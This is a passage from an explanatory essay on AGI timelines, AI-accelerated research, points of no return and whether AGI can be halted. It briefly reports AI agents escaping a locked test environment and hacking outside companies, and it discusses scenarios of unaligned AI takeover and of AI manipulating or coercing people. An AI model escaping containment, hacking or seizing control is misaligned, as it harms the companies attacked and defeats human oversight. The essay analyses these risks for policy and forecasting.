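METR has since looked for the speed-up directly, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and their estimate falls to 1.4 when they include models from all developers.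 Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

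A doubling of pace is a large effect, but it doesn't settle whether the condition holds. The condition requires research to keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. A better tool can double the speed just once, and Anthropic's staff and computing power have both grown a lot. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons, when Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason step by step.

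A more direct approach is to give people different AI models and compare how much research they get done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. If every new model gave a gain like that across all of AI research, b would be large. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured goal.

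### Choosing what to try

Anthropic says that Claude still lags well behind people in judgement, such as choosing goals. In one of its tests, staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's move 64% of the time. But when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

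*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on one part of this judgement, the design of experiments. It used eight open-ended AI research problems. A model or a person proposed an experiment, a separate AI coder ran it, and the model or person used the result to decide what to try next, with up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. All of them had the same coder, so programming skill made no difference.

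The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

Other results from the same test are less dramatic. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of the computing used, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from noise. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to real research. The efficiency of the two models they tried then roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure.

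They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found that every component already existed in the literature. This is limited evidence about the models' inventiveness, because the human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, and forty hours on one chip may not leave much room for invention.

TasteVal gives contestants the problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose a good one. Two studies suggest that models are weaker at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed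 to pick better questions.

Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which had left out this kind of judgement. If AI ran every experiment and no research money went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself for most of the plausible range of values. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that judgement improves as fast in a frontier laboratory as on eight small problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Still, it suggests that automating the last part of the work matters much more than automating the first 80% of the code.

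### Limits set by computing power

An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for its experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra thinking soon stops helping. But if a clever enough researcher can predict results without running the experiment, it can make much more progress with the same number of chips.

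TasteVal offers a little evidence that some substitution is possible. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it waited for results, it used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but its total cost rose 53%. The uncertainty range for the efficiency gain included no gain.

Anthropic expects computing power to determine how fast AI improves if AI ever takes over its own development completely. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on a growing supply of computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth. For now, Kwa estimates that the supply is tripling each year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

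More chips can therefore keep AI improving rapidly, though without an explosion, even if the feedback condition never holds. This progress would depend on chip production, electricity supply and investment, all of which can slow down.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the wider world wouldn't change suddenly even if AI reached AGI, whether through an intelligence explosion or by some other route. In a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they say that AGI is not a milestone.

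Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had worked and it affected the war almost immediately. They think AGI will have neither property. No particular level of capability has special significance, so there is no milestone to observe, and a more capable system changes little until people use it.

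AGI would still have to be put to use across firms and households, a process economists call diffusion. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to diffuse. Firms have to find useful products, train their workers and reorganise how they operate, while governments work out rules. Diffusion also depends on other inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steam power alone was not enough to cause an industrial revolution, since the Roman Empire had it and did not industrialise. During the Industrial Revolution itself, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and was remarkable because it continued for decades.

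They argue that a company's declaration of AGI would therefore not help anyone decide what to do. A hospital would still need to know whether the system reads scans reliably and whether the law allows it to act on them. OpenAI's announcement about Astra in September 2026 fits this argument fairly well. But "no implications for businesses" was too strong when they wrote it, because a contract can make a declaration of AGI matter, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI then depended on one.

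The economic figures so far mostly support them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He finds that the building boom had raised US output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the total effect is about 0.6%.

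These estimates describe the effect of spending on AI, not of using it. Furman leaves productivity out of the calculation and says the signs of a gain are "debatable and not large". He also warns that the calculation is one model and not the definitive truth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds small effects on productivity. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

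In July, Furman described three groups of firms to Feng (2026) for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI. Most haven't adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. Furman expects the others to follow, and thinks US productivity growth could rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. That would be a big improvement over a generation, but it is far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

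Small effects in 2026 don't prove that much better systems would also take effect slowly. People had to redesign factories and offices around past technologies. An AI that could do the redesigning might shorten the wait, but nobody has good evidence on that yet.

### A fast laboratory in a slow economy

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow diffusion limits AI's effect on the economy but may not limit research inside an AI company. Such a company can use its own model to write code without persuading cautious customers or waiting for a regulator. At Anthropic, Claude took over most of the coding in about fifteen months.

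Laboratories also face delays. Anthropic reports that once Claude was producing far more code, human reviewers became the new bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor mention others, including the cost of computing, the need to gather real-world data, and researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement might be possible and could cause some sudden effects even if diffusion stays slow. They want early warning systems for it. They add that this does not justify treating AGI as a milestone, because AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement.

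Both sides may therefore be right about different kinds of work. Anthropic accepts that even fully automated AI development wouldn't immediately change how factories produce goods or how societies organise themselves. A drug trial that has to follow patients for years will still take years. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could improve very quickly at AI research without improving nearly as much at other paid work.

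Some effects don't have to wait for the whole economy, though, because a small number of users can cause them. Anthropic says that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a security project, and that fixing them was then the slow part. An attacker with a similar model wouldn't have to wait for any firm to reorganise. If AI capabilities jumped, sudden effects would probably appear first in areas like this, where software acts on software, and much later in hospitals and on building sites.

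### Toner's more specific milestones

Toner notes that people often use "AGI" to predict a phase change, after which "things will be a whole other way". In place of the term, she offers four developments that might cause such a change. Some could be much more sudden than others.

**Fully automated AI research** is the strongest candidate for a sudden change, even if automation itself advances gradually. If people still do 10% of the work at the old speed, the whole process can be at most ten times as fast, however quick the machines are. At 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks could therefore cause a jump in speed larger than the gain from automating all the earlier ones. Computing power would then set the limit, and the feedback condition would determine whether the jump turned into an explosion. AI had not reached this stage in October 2026. According to Globaia's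 summary of METR's findings, it was helping researchers but could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Toner associates AI that is as adaptable as people with massive and irrecoverable job loss. This adaptability could arrive abruptly, for example in a model that learns a new job the way a new employee does. Employers would have to reorganise less to use such a model than to use today's systems, so it might spread faster than earlier technologies. But the job losses would still result from millions of separate decisions by employers, and would probably take years.

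**Self-sufficient AI** would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else. It would need mines, factories, power stations and robots to run them, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. This is probably the least sudden of the four, unless an intelligence explosion came first and sped up the building.

An AI system might become conscious, or otherwise deserve moral consideration, between one version and the next without anyone noticing. Any wider effects would begin when people came to believe it was conscious, and they might argue about that for decades.

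## What could be irreversible about AGI, and whether its arrival can be stopped

A change can take decades and still be permanent, so slow diffusion wouldn't rule out a point of no return, only make it harder to date. Fry dates it to the arrival of AGI. A researcher worried about AI risk had earlier used the phrase for a day that may come before AGI exists.

### Kokotajlo's definition

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people working to reduce AI risk should plan their careers around the date when they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which could come years before an AI takes over. If the takeover were to happen in 2040, for example, a research career that produced results in 2038 could be too late. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about other catastrophes, where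 the time when somebody can still act may also be long before the event.

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has a superhuman AGI confined to its own machines, but nobody knows how to align it (get it to pursue the aims people intend). Competitors will soon build and release their own unaligned systems, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The only defence will be another unaligned system. An AI conquest might take years, but nobody can prevent it any more.

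The other two examples don't involve AGI. In one, weak, narrow AI systems might spread through the economy and improve faster than safety research does, while earning so much money that any attempt to slow them down fails politically. In the other, AI might be good only at persuasion. Public debate could then become so tribal that no government or AI company would listen to a warning, or the people giving the warnings might themselves stop thinking clearly.

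The political examples are less final than the example of the confined AGI, because movements lose influence and regain it, often after an accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. That same month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a call for ways to slow development. It would have been premature to conclude in 2025 that the money had made slowing down politically impossible. Kokotajlo allows that influence may fade over several years and may already have begun to fade, but it can also grow.

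### The falling ball

A reader objected that Kokotajlo's post treats the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it is partly a fact about the people planning. The reader gave the example of a one-kilogram ball in free fall and asked at what moment it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground.

The point of no return for a falling ball depends on the strength of the net meant to catch it. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. A net that can absorb 19.6 units of momentum will catch it during the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong will catch it during the first four. It would therefore be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

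Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the definition already refers to a "we" with a certain amount of influence. The reader still objected that influence is probably lost through many small events, some of them decades old, so there may be no single moment to identify. That description seems right, but a rough deadline can still help someone who has to choose a career this year.

The objection applies more strongly to Fry's sentence, which doesn't specify a means of stopping AGI. A company with an off switch, a parliament with a law and two superpowers with a treaty could have different last chances to stop the same AGI. Improving the means of stopping it would also change the date of the last chance.

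### Five things that might be irreversible

The phrase "point of no return" covers at least five different losses.

| What becomes permanent | The loss | Who suffers it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The option of not knowing how to build AGI | Everyone |
| Development | The power to halt further work on AI | Governments and AI companies |
| Danger | The chance to make a catastrophe much less likely | People trying to reduce the risk, and those they want to protect |
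| Self-sufficiency | The leverage people have because AI needs them | Humanity as a whole |
| Lock-in | The ability to change who rules, or by what values | Later generations, and anyone outside the ruling group |

**Knowledge** is the easiest case of irreversibility to establish. Once researchers publish a method, or a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), nobody can recall every copy. This doesn't require AGI and has been true of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, since 2017. Building AGI wouldn't guarantee it either, because a company could build one in secret and delete it, though news that it had worked would encourage everyone else.

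Even knowledge can be lost. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that nobody has fully written down and that could disappear with the designers. People also don't always use the knowledge they keep. They still know how to make the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but hardly anyone makes them.

"A point of no return for developing AI technology" more naturally means **development that nobody can halt**. AGI could bring this about by doing the work of scarce researchers, so that a small group could continue after a large company stopped, or by becoming so useful that no government would dare switch it off. But AGI might also help a government find secret data centres, which would make development easier to halt, so its arrival wouldn't necessarily make development unstoppable. Development could also become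 unstoppable before AGI exists, because cheap chips and published methods could put it beyond any authority's control.

Kokotajlo's definition is about **the chance to reduce the danger**. Two of his examples show that people could lose this chance without AGI, but they could also still have it after AGI arrives. If the first AGI turned out to be fairly easy to control, its owners could put thousands of copies to work on safety, and the risk might be easier to reduce than before.

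Losing control of an AI system need not be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard it is to interrupt that harm. A "deviation" causes some damage and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as when humanity goes extinct. They found that official definitions differ on whether the loss must be permanent. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that it is irreversible, while the one in the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

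The July hacking incident at OpenAI looks like a deviation on this scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That disaster would presumably count as bounded, because people could recover from it. It would not be a point of no return for humanity, though it might be one for some companies.

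In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed replacing AGI with a different milestone, **self-sufficient AI**. AI systems would reach it if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Today's systems clearly can't do this. They would have to keep the power stations running and repair the buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out.

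People would lose their leverage over AI. At present, AI would stop working fairly soon if the engineers who maintain the grid and the chip factories stayed home. This matters even if nobody threatens to stop work, because an AI system that harmed enough people would also harm itself.

AI probably needs something like AGI to become self-sufficient, but AGI isn't enough, because a system capable of running a power station might never be used to run one. Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition depends on deployment, because this exposes a real disagreement about how quickly deployment will happen. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, since they are keen on technology and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, and would presumably expect it to spread slowly in places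 like mines and power stations. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible by about 2031 and more likely than not by 2036.

Self-sufficiency and takeover don't have to happen together. Cotra thinks that AI could gain firm control of the world while still depending on people for some physical tasks, by manipulating or coercing them. An AI that could survive without people might also still obey them. Extinction is more closely tied to self-sufficiency than takeover is, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would also destroy itself.

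**Lock-in** would last longest. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain why no regime has lasted forever: rulers die, their successors want different things, officials become disloyal, and later generations reinterpret the founding documents. AGI could remove each of these causes. An institution could store an exact digital description of its values, or a digital mind that held them, and keep copies in many places so that it could find and correct errors. Its AI officials wouldn't age, and it could check each new one against the original. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution, if it could also defeat outside threats, could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

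Even if AGI made this feasible, somebody would still have to set up the institution and either defeat the other great powers or get most of them to agree. So AGI is close to necessary for lock-in on that scale but far from sufficient. Whether lock-in would be bad depends on what gets locked in. A permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe, but many people would accept a permanent ban on slavery.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that people could permanently lose power without a dictator seizing it or an AI rebelling. They note that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, that need weakens. A state that raises most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, and citizens with less political power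 are less able to protect their economic position.

Nobody knows how secure people's votes and property would be in a country that needed no one's labour. Pensioners have both, so rights don't always depend on being useful, but pensioners live in countries where most adults still work, and they can count on those adults to defend institutions that everybody uses. People could lose their influence without any single system being generally intelligent, since many narrow ones could do the same work between them. AGI wouldn't be enough to cause that loss by itself, because voters could act while they still had influence.

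The point of no return can therefore come before or after AGI. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public. The chance to reduce the danger might disappear before AGI, or increase after it. Self-sufficiency and lock-in would probably come after AGI, and might never come if people decided to keep running the power stations and sharing political power.

### Altman's event horizon

In June 2025 Sam Altman opened an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can escape. Taken literally, Altman's claim is stronger than Fry's, because it means we have already passed the point of no return.

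Altman was right about knowledge, since by 2025 the main methods for training large language models were public and anyone could download capable models. But this had been true for some years and doesn't show that a takeoff had started.

If Altman meant that nobody could halt development, his own company later showed that he was wrong. He said the July 2026 hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. According to Axios, he then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. One company's pause is far from a worldwide halt, but even that would be impossible if AI development had passed an event horizon.

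Altman's 2025 essay doesn't describe a lost chance to reduce the danger either, since he went on to say that people should solve the alignment problem. AI was not self-sufficient in 2025 and isn't now, and no one has locked in their power. The most charitable reading is that he was describing momentum, because AI had begun to help with AI research and he expected this to continue. METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gives that reading some support. But a process with great momentum can still be stopped.

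### Whether anyone can stop AGI from being built

Another argument is that AGI will arrive whatever anyone decides. In January 2026 Dario Amodei called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable.

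The usual case for inevitability has three premises:

1. Many companies and countries want AGI.
2. None of them can stop the others.
3. No agreement between them would hold.

It also assumes that AGI is technically possible, which is likely but is a separate matter from whether anyone can prevent it.

Many companies want AGI, but many people don't want it soon, or on any terms now available. The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people had signed a 2025 call for a moratorium on superintelligence, though not on AGI itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance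 tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, which they said the world lacks. They didn't ask for a pause.

The signatories say nobody has slowed down because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after a standard example in game theory. If only one of two laboratories slows down, the other wins the market. Each therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do, even if both would have preferred to slow down together. An agreement doesn't help much, because each gains by breaking it.

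The signatories' fears suggest that the race could be what game theorists call a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt each other. Similarly, a laboratory that would rather slow down with its rival than win a race that might end in catastrophe has no reason to cheat if it trusts the rival to slow down too. Such laboratories mainly need a way to check on each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need punishments for cheating. Which game they are in depends on how much their leaders fear the outcome, and the leaders clearly differ on that.

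### Who can stop whom

The US government can act quickly against the best-funded AI companies, so the premise that nobody can stop other developers is false inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures restricted finished models but not research.

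The US government has mostly chosen not to restrain the development of AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal adoption of industry self-regulation. It provides for outside evaluators and board oversight, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Most of the leading American AI developers are few enough that their representatives fitted around one table, so the government lacks the will to restrain them more than the power.

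Stopping a company in another country is harder, and the best tool is restricting its supply of chips. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and their production depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The United States already restricts exports of these chips to China, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that it tightened the restrictions again in November. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city.

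### Whether agreements hold

People have restrained dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety rules and resumed the work. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was less effective. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

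Nuclear weapons are the most instructive case. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Treaties, alliances and threats all helped limit their spread. It also helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can count. Advanced chips could play a similar role for AI. But nuclear restraint began after the bomb had been invented, and it limited only how many countries had one.

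These examples show that some agreements hold, but they are weaker evidence about AGI. The biologists paused for months, not decades, and the chemical industry had substitutes to sell. Nobody expected refrigerants to double a country's growth rate, as some people expect AGI to do.

The United States and China have at least started talking about AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails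 because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance. They discussed superintelligence but not what it means.

None of this limits what either country may build, but it may be a first step toward such limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. If the more aggressive AI forecasts are right, though, the two countries won't have nine years to agree on limits for AI.

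### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wants to slow it down. The essay, published on November 30, proposes a law for frontier AI companies with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. The evaluators would have the same access as employees. In his September essay, Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and players in a stag hunt need such verification.

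The most novel part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already slowed down slightly on its own. It adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei said it might lengthen the wait over time. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

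A fixed wait after each new model slows accelerating research only slightly at first, but much more later. In the hypothetical laboratory, each doubling of efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The example assumes that each doubling produces one new model and that work on the next can't begin until the wait is over.

| Wait after each new model | Time for five doublings | Most new models possible in a year |
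|---|---|---|
| None | about 37 months | No limit |
| 14 days | about 38 months | 26 |
| 90 days | about 48 months | 4 |

Any required wait limits the laboratory's pace, however capable its models become. It would have less effect in practice, because older models would continue doing research during the wait and a company might dispute what counts as a new model. But the rule would still be a fairly undemanding precaution, since it would hardly affect progress in an ordinary year and would prevent runaway progress.

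Congress hasn't passed it. The plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could still resist. (Whether a slowdown would also suit the companies now in the lead is a fair question, and a separate one.)

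### Rivals and falling costs

The best argument for inevitability starts from the rivalry between the United States and China. Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. Chinese critics have called the American proposals for pacing a "Cold War tactic". TechRadar asked a panel of experts about that phrase in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Each country has some reason for suspicion. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but also keep it short of chips, and a Chinese official could reasonably see the second aim as the real one.

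The argument that rivalry makes AGI inevitable is weaker than it seems. If each of two rival governments builds AGI only because it is sure the other will, both are driven largely by their belief that AGI is inevitable, and better verification could change that belief. The argument is much stronger if one of them would build AGI regardless. Neither government has said clearly whether it would, and both have reasons to keep the other guessing.

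Gains in training efficiency are a harder problem, because they don't depend on what anyone believes. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take roughly 550 in five years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 550 would fit in an ordinary commercial building. An agreement that relied on counting chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually cover universities and medium-sized firms.

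A halt would also slow this trend, because researchers discover better methods partly by running large experiments. But people could still think of better methods and use the chips they already have.

A worldwide ban would also have to hold every year, because one successful attempt to build AGI would defeat it. If the ban had a 5% chance of failing in any given year, it would have about a 64% chance of failing within twenty years. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 18%. Nobody can estimate the real annual risk, and it would probably rise as the cost of building AGI fell. So if AGI is possible, it seems likely that someone will eventually build it.

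Fry needs a much stronger claim than "eventually", since AGI in 2070 would be no reason to buy shares this year. An eventual arrival also leaves room for Kokotajlo's risk reducers. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two now, however, could greatly reduce the danger.

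## How strong the evidence is that AGI is near

A forecast of AGI is testable only if it includes a definition, a date, a probability and a way to settle whether it happened. Weather forecasters supply all four when they give a 70% chance of at least a millimetre of rain at Heathrow tomorrow, which can be checked against the rain gauge there. The forecast "rain is coming" supplies none of them and can't be tested, because it will come true eventually.

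A forecaster who says that AGI "could" arrive by 2028, without giving a probability, will be right whatever happens. A forecast of 65% can be scored, although a single outcome can't prove it wrong. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 65% forecast scores about 0.12 if AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The average over many forecasts shows whether a forecaster does better than someone who always answers 50%. Nobody has a long record of forecasting AGI itself, so any track record has to come mostly from smaller predictions.

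### Four well-known claims

| Claim | Definition | Deadline | Probability | Way to settle it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | Smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | None | Failed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | None | None | None | Can't be scored |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | None | A proposed test | Running |
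| Shane Legg, November 2026 | The cognitive things people can typically do | End of 2027 | 65% | None agreed | Running |

Musk made his claim in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He said AGI, in the same sense Fry uses, would probably arrive "next year, within two years". The two-year deadline passed in April 2026. A month earlier, the best AI systems were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Musk had already moved the date in January 2026, when he told the World Economic Forum that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027.

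Altman wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. But a company could know how to build something and still need ten years to get the chips. He made a more useful prediction in the same post, that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The word "might" makes this hard to prove wrong, but it wasn't a bad guess. In the last weeks of that year, coding agents became good enough to take over substantial projects.

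*'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports Hassabis's forecast and his remark that "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to test whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test is clever but hard to run fairly, because much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. A failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. A pass would be astonishing, but it would leave most human cognitive abilities untested.

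Legg's forecast comes closest to having all four parts. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he put the chance above 50% and offered 65% as a provisional figure. The forecast lacks a way to judge whether it came true, though the unfinished ten-faculty tests from Legg and his DeepMind colleagues could eventually provide one. Legg has also been unusually consistent. In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was a small start-up and most researchers thought such dates were silly, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

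Another company forecast will soon reach its target date. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI's mathematical results this year would satisfy part of that description. Reaching that level in most disciplines is much harder, and Anthropic didn't say who would judge whether AI had done so.

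### Errors in both directions

People have been predicting AGI too early for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

Sceptics have a poor record too, mostly on narrower predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' median answer was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

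The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take a decade to get right. Two months later he called them a "powerful alien tool", Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on January 14 and within weeks found those about software engineering "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

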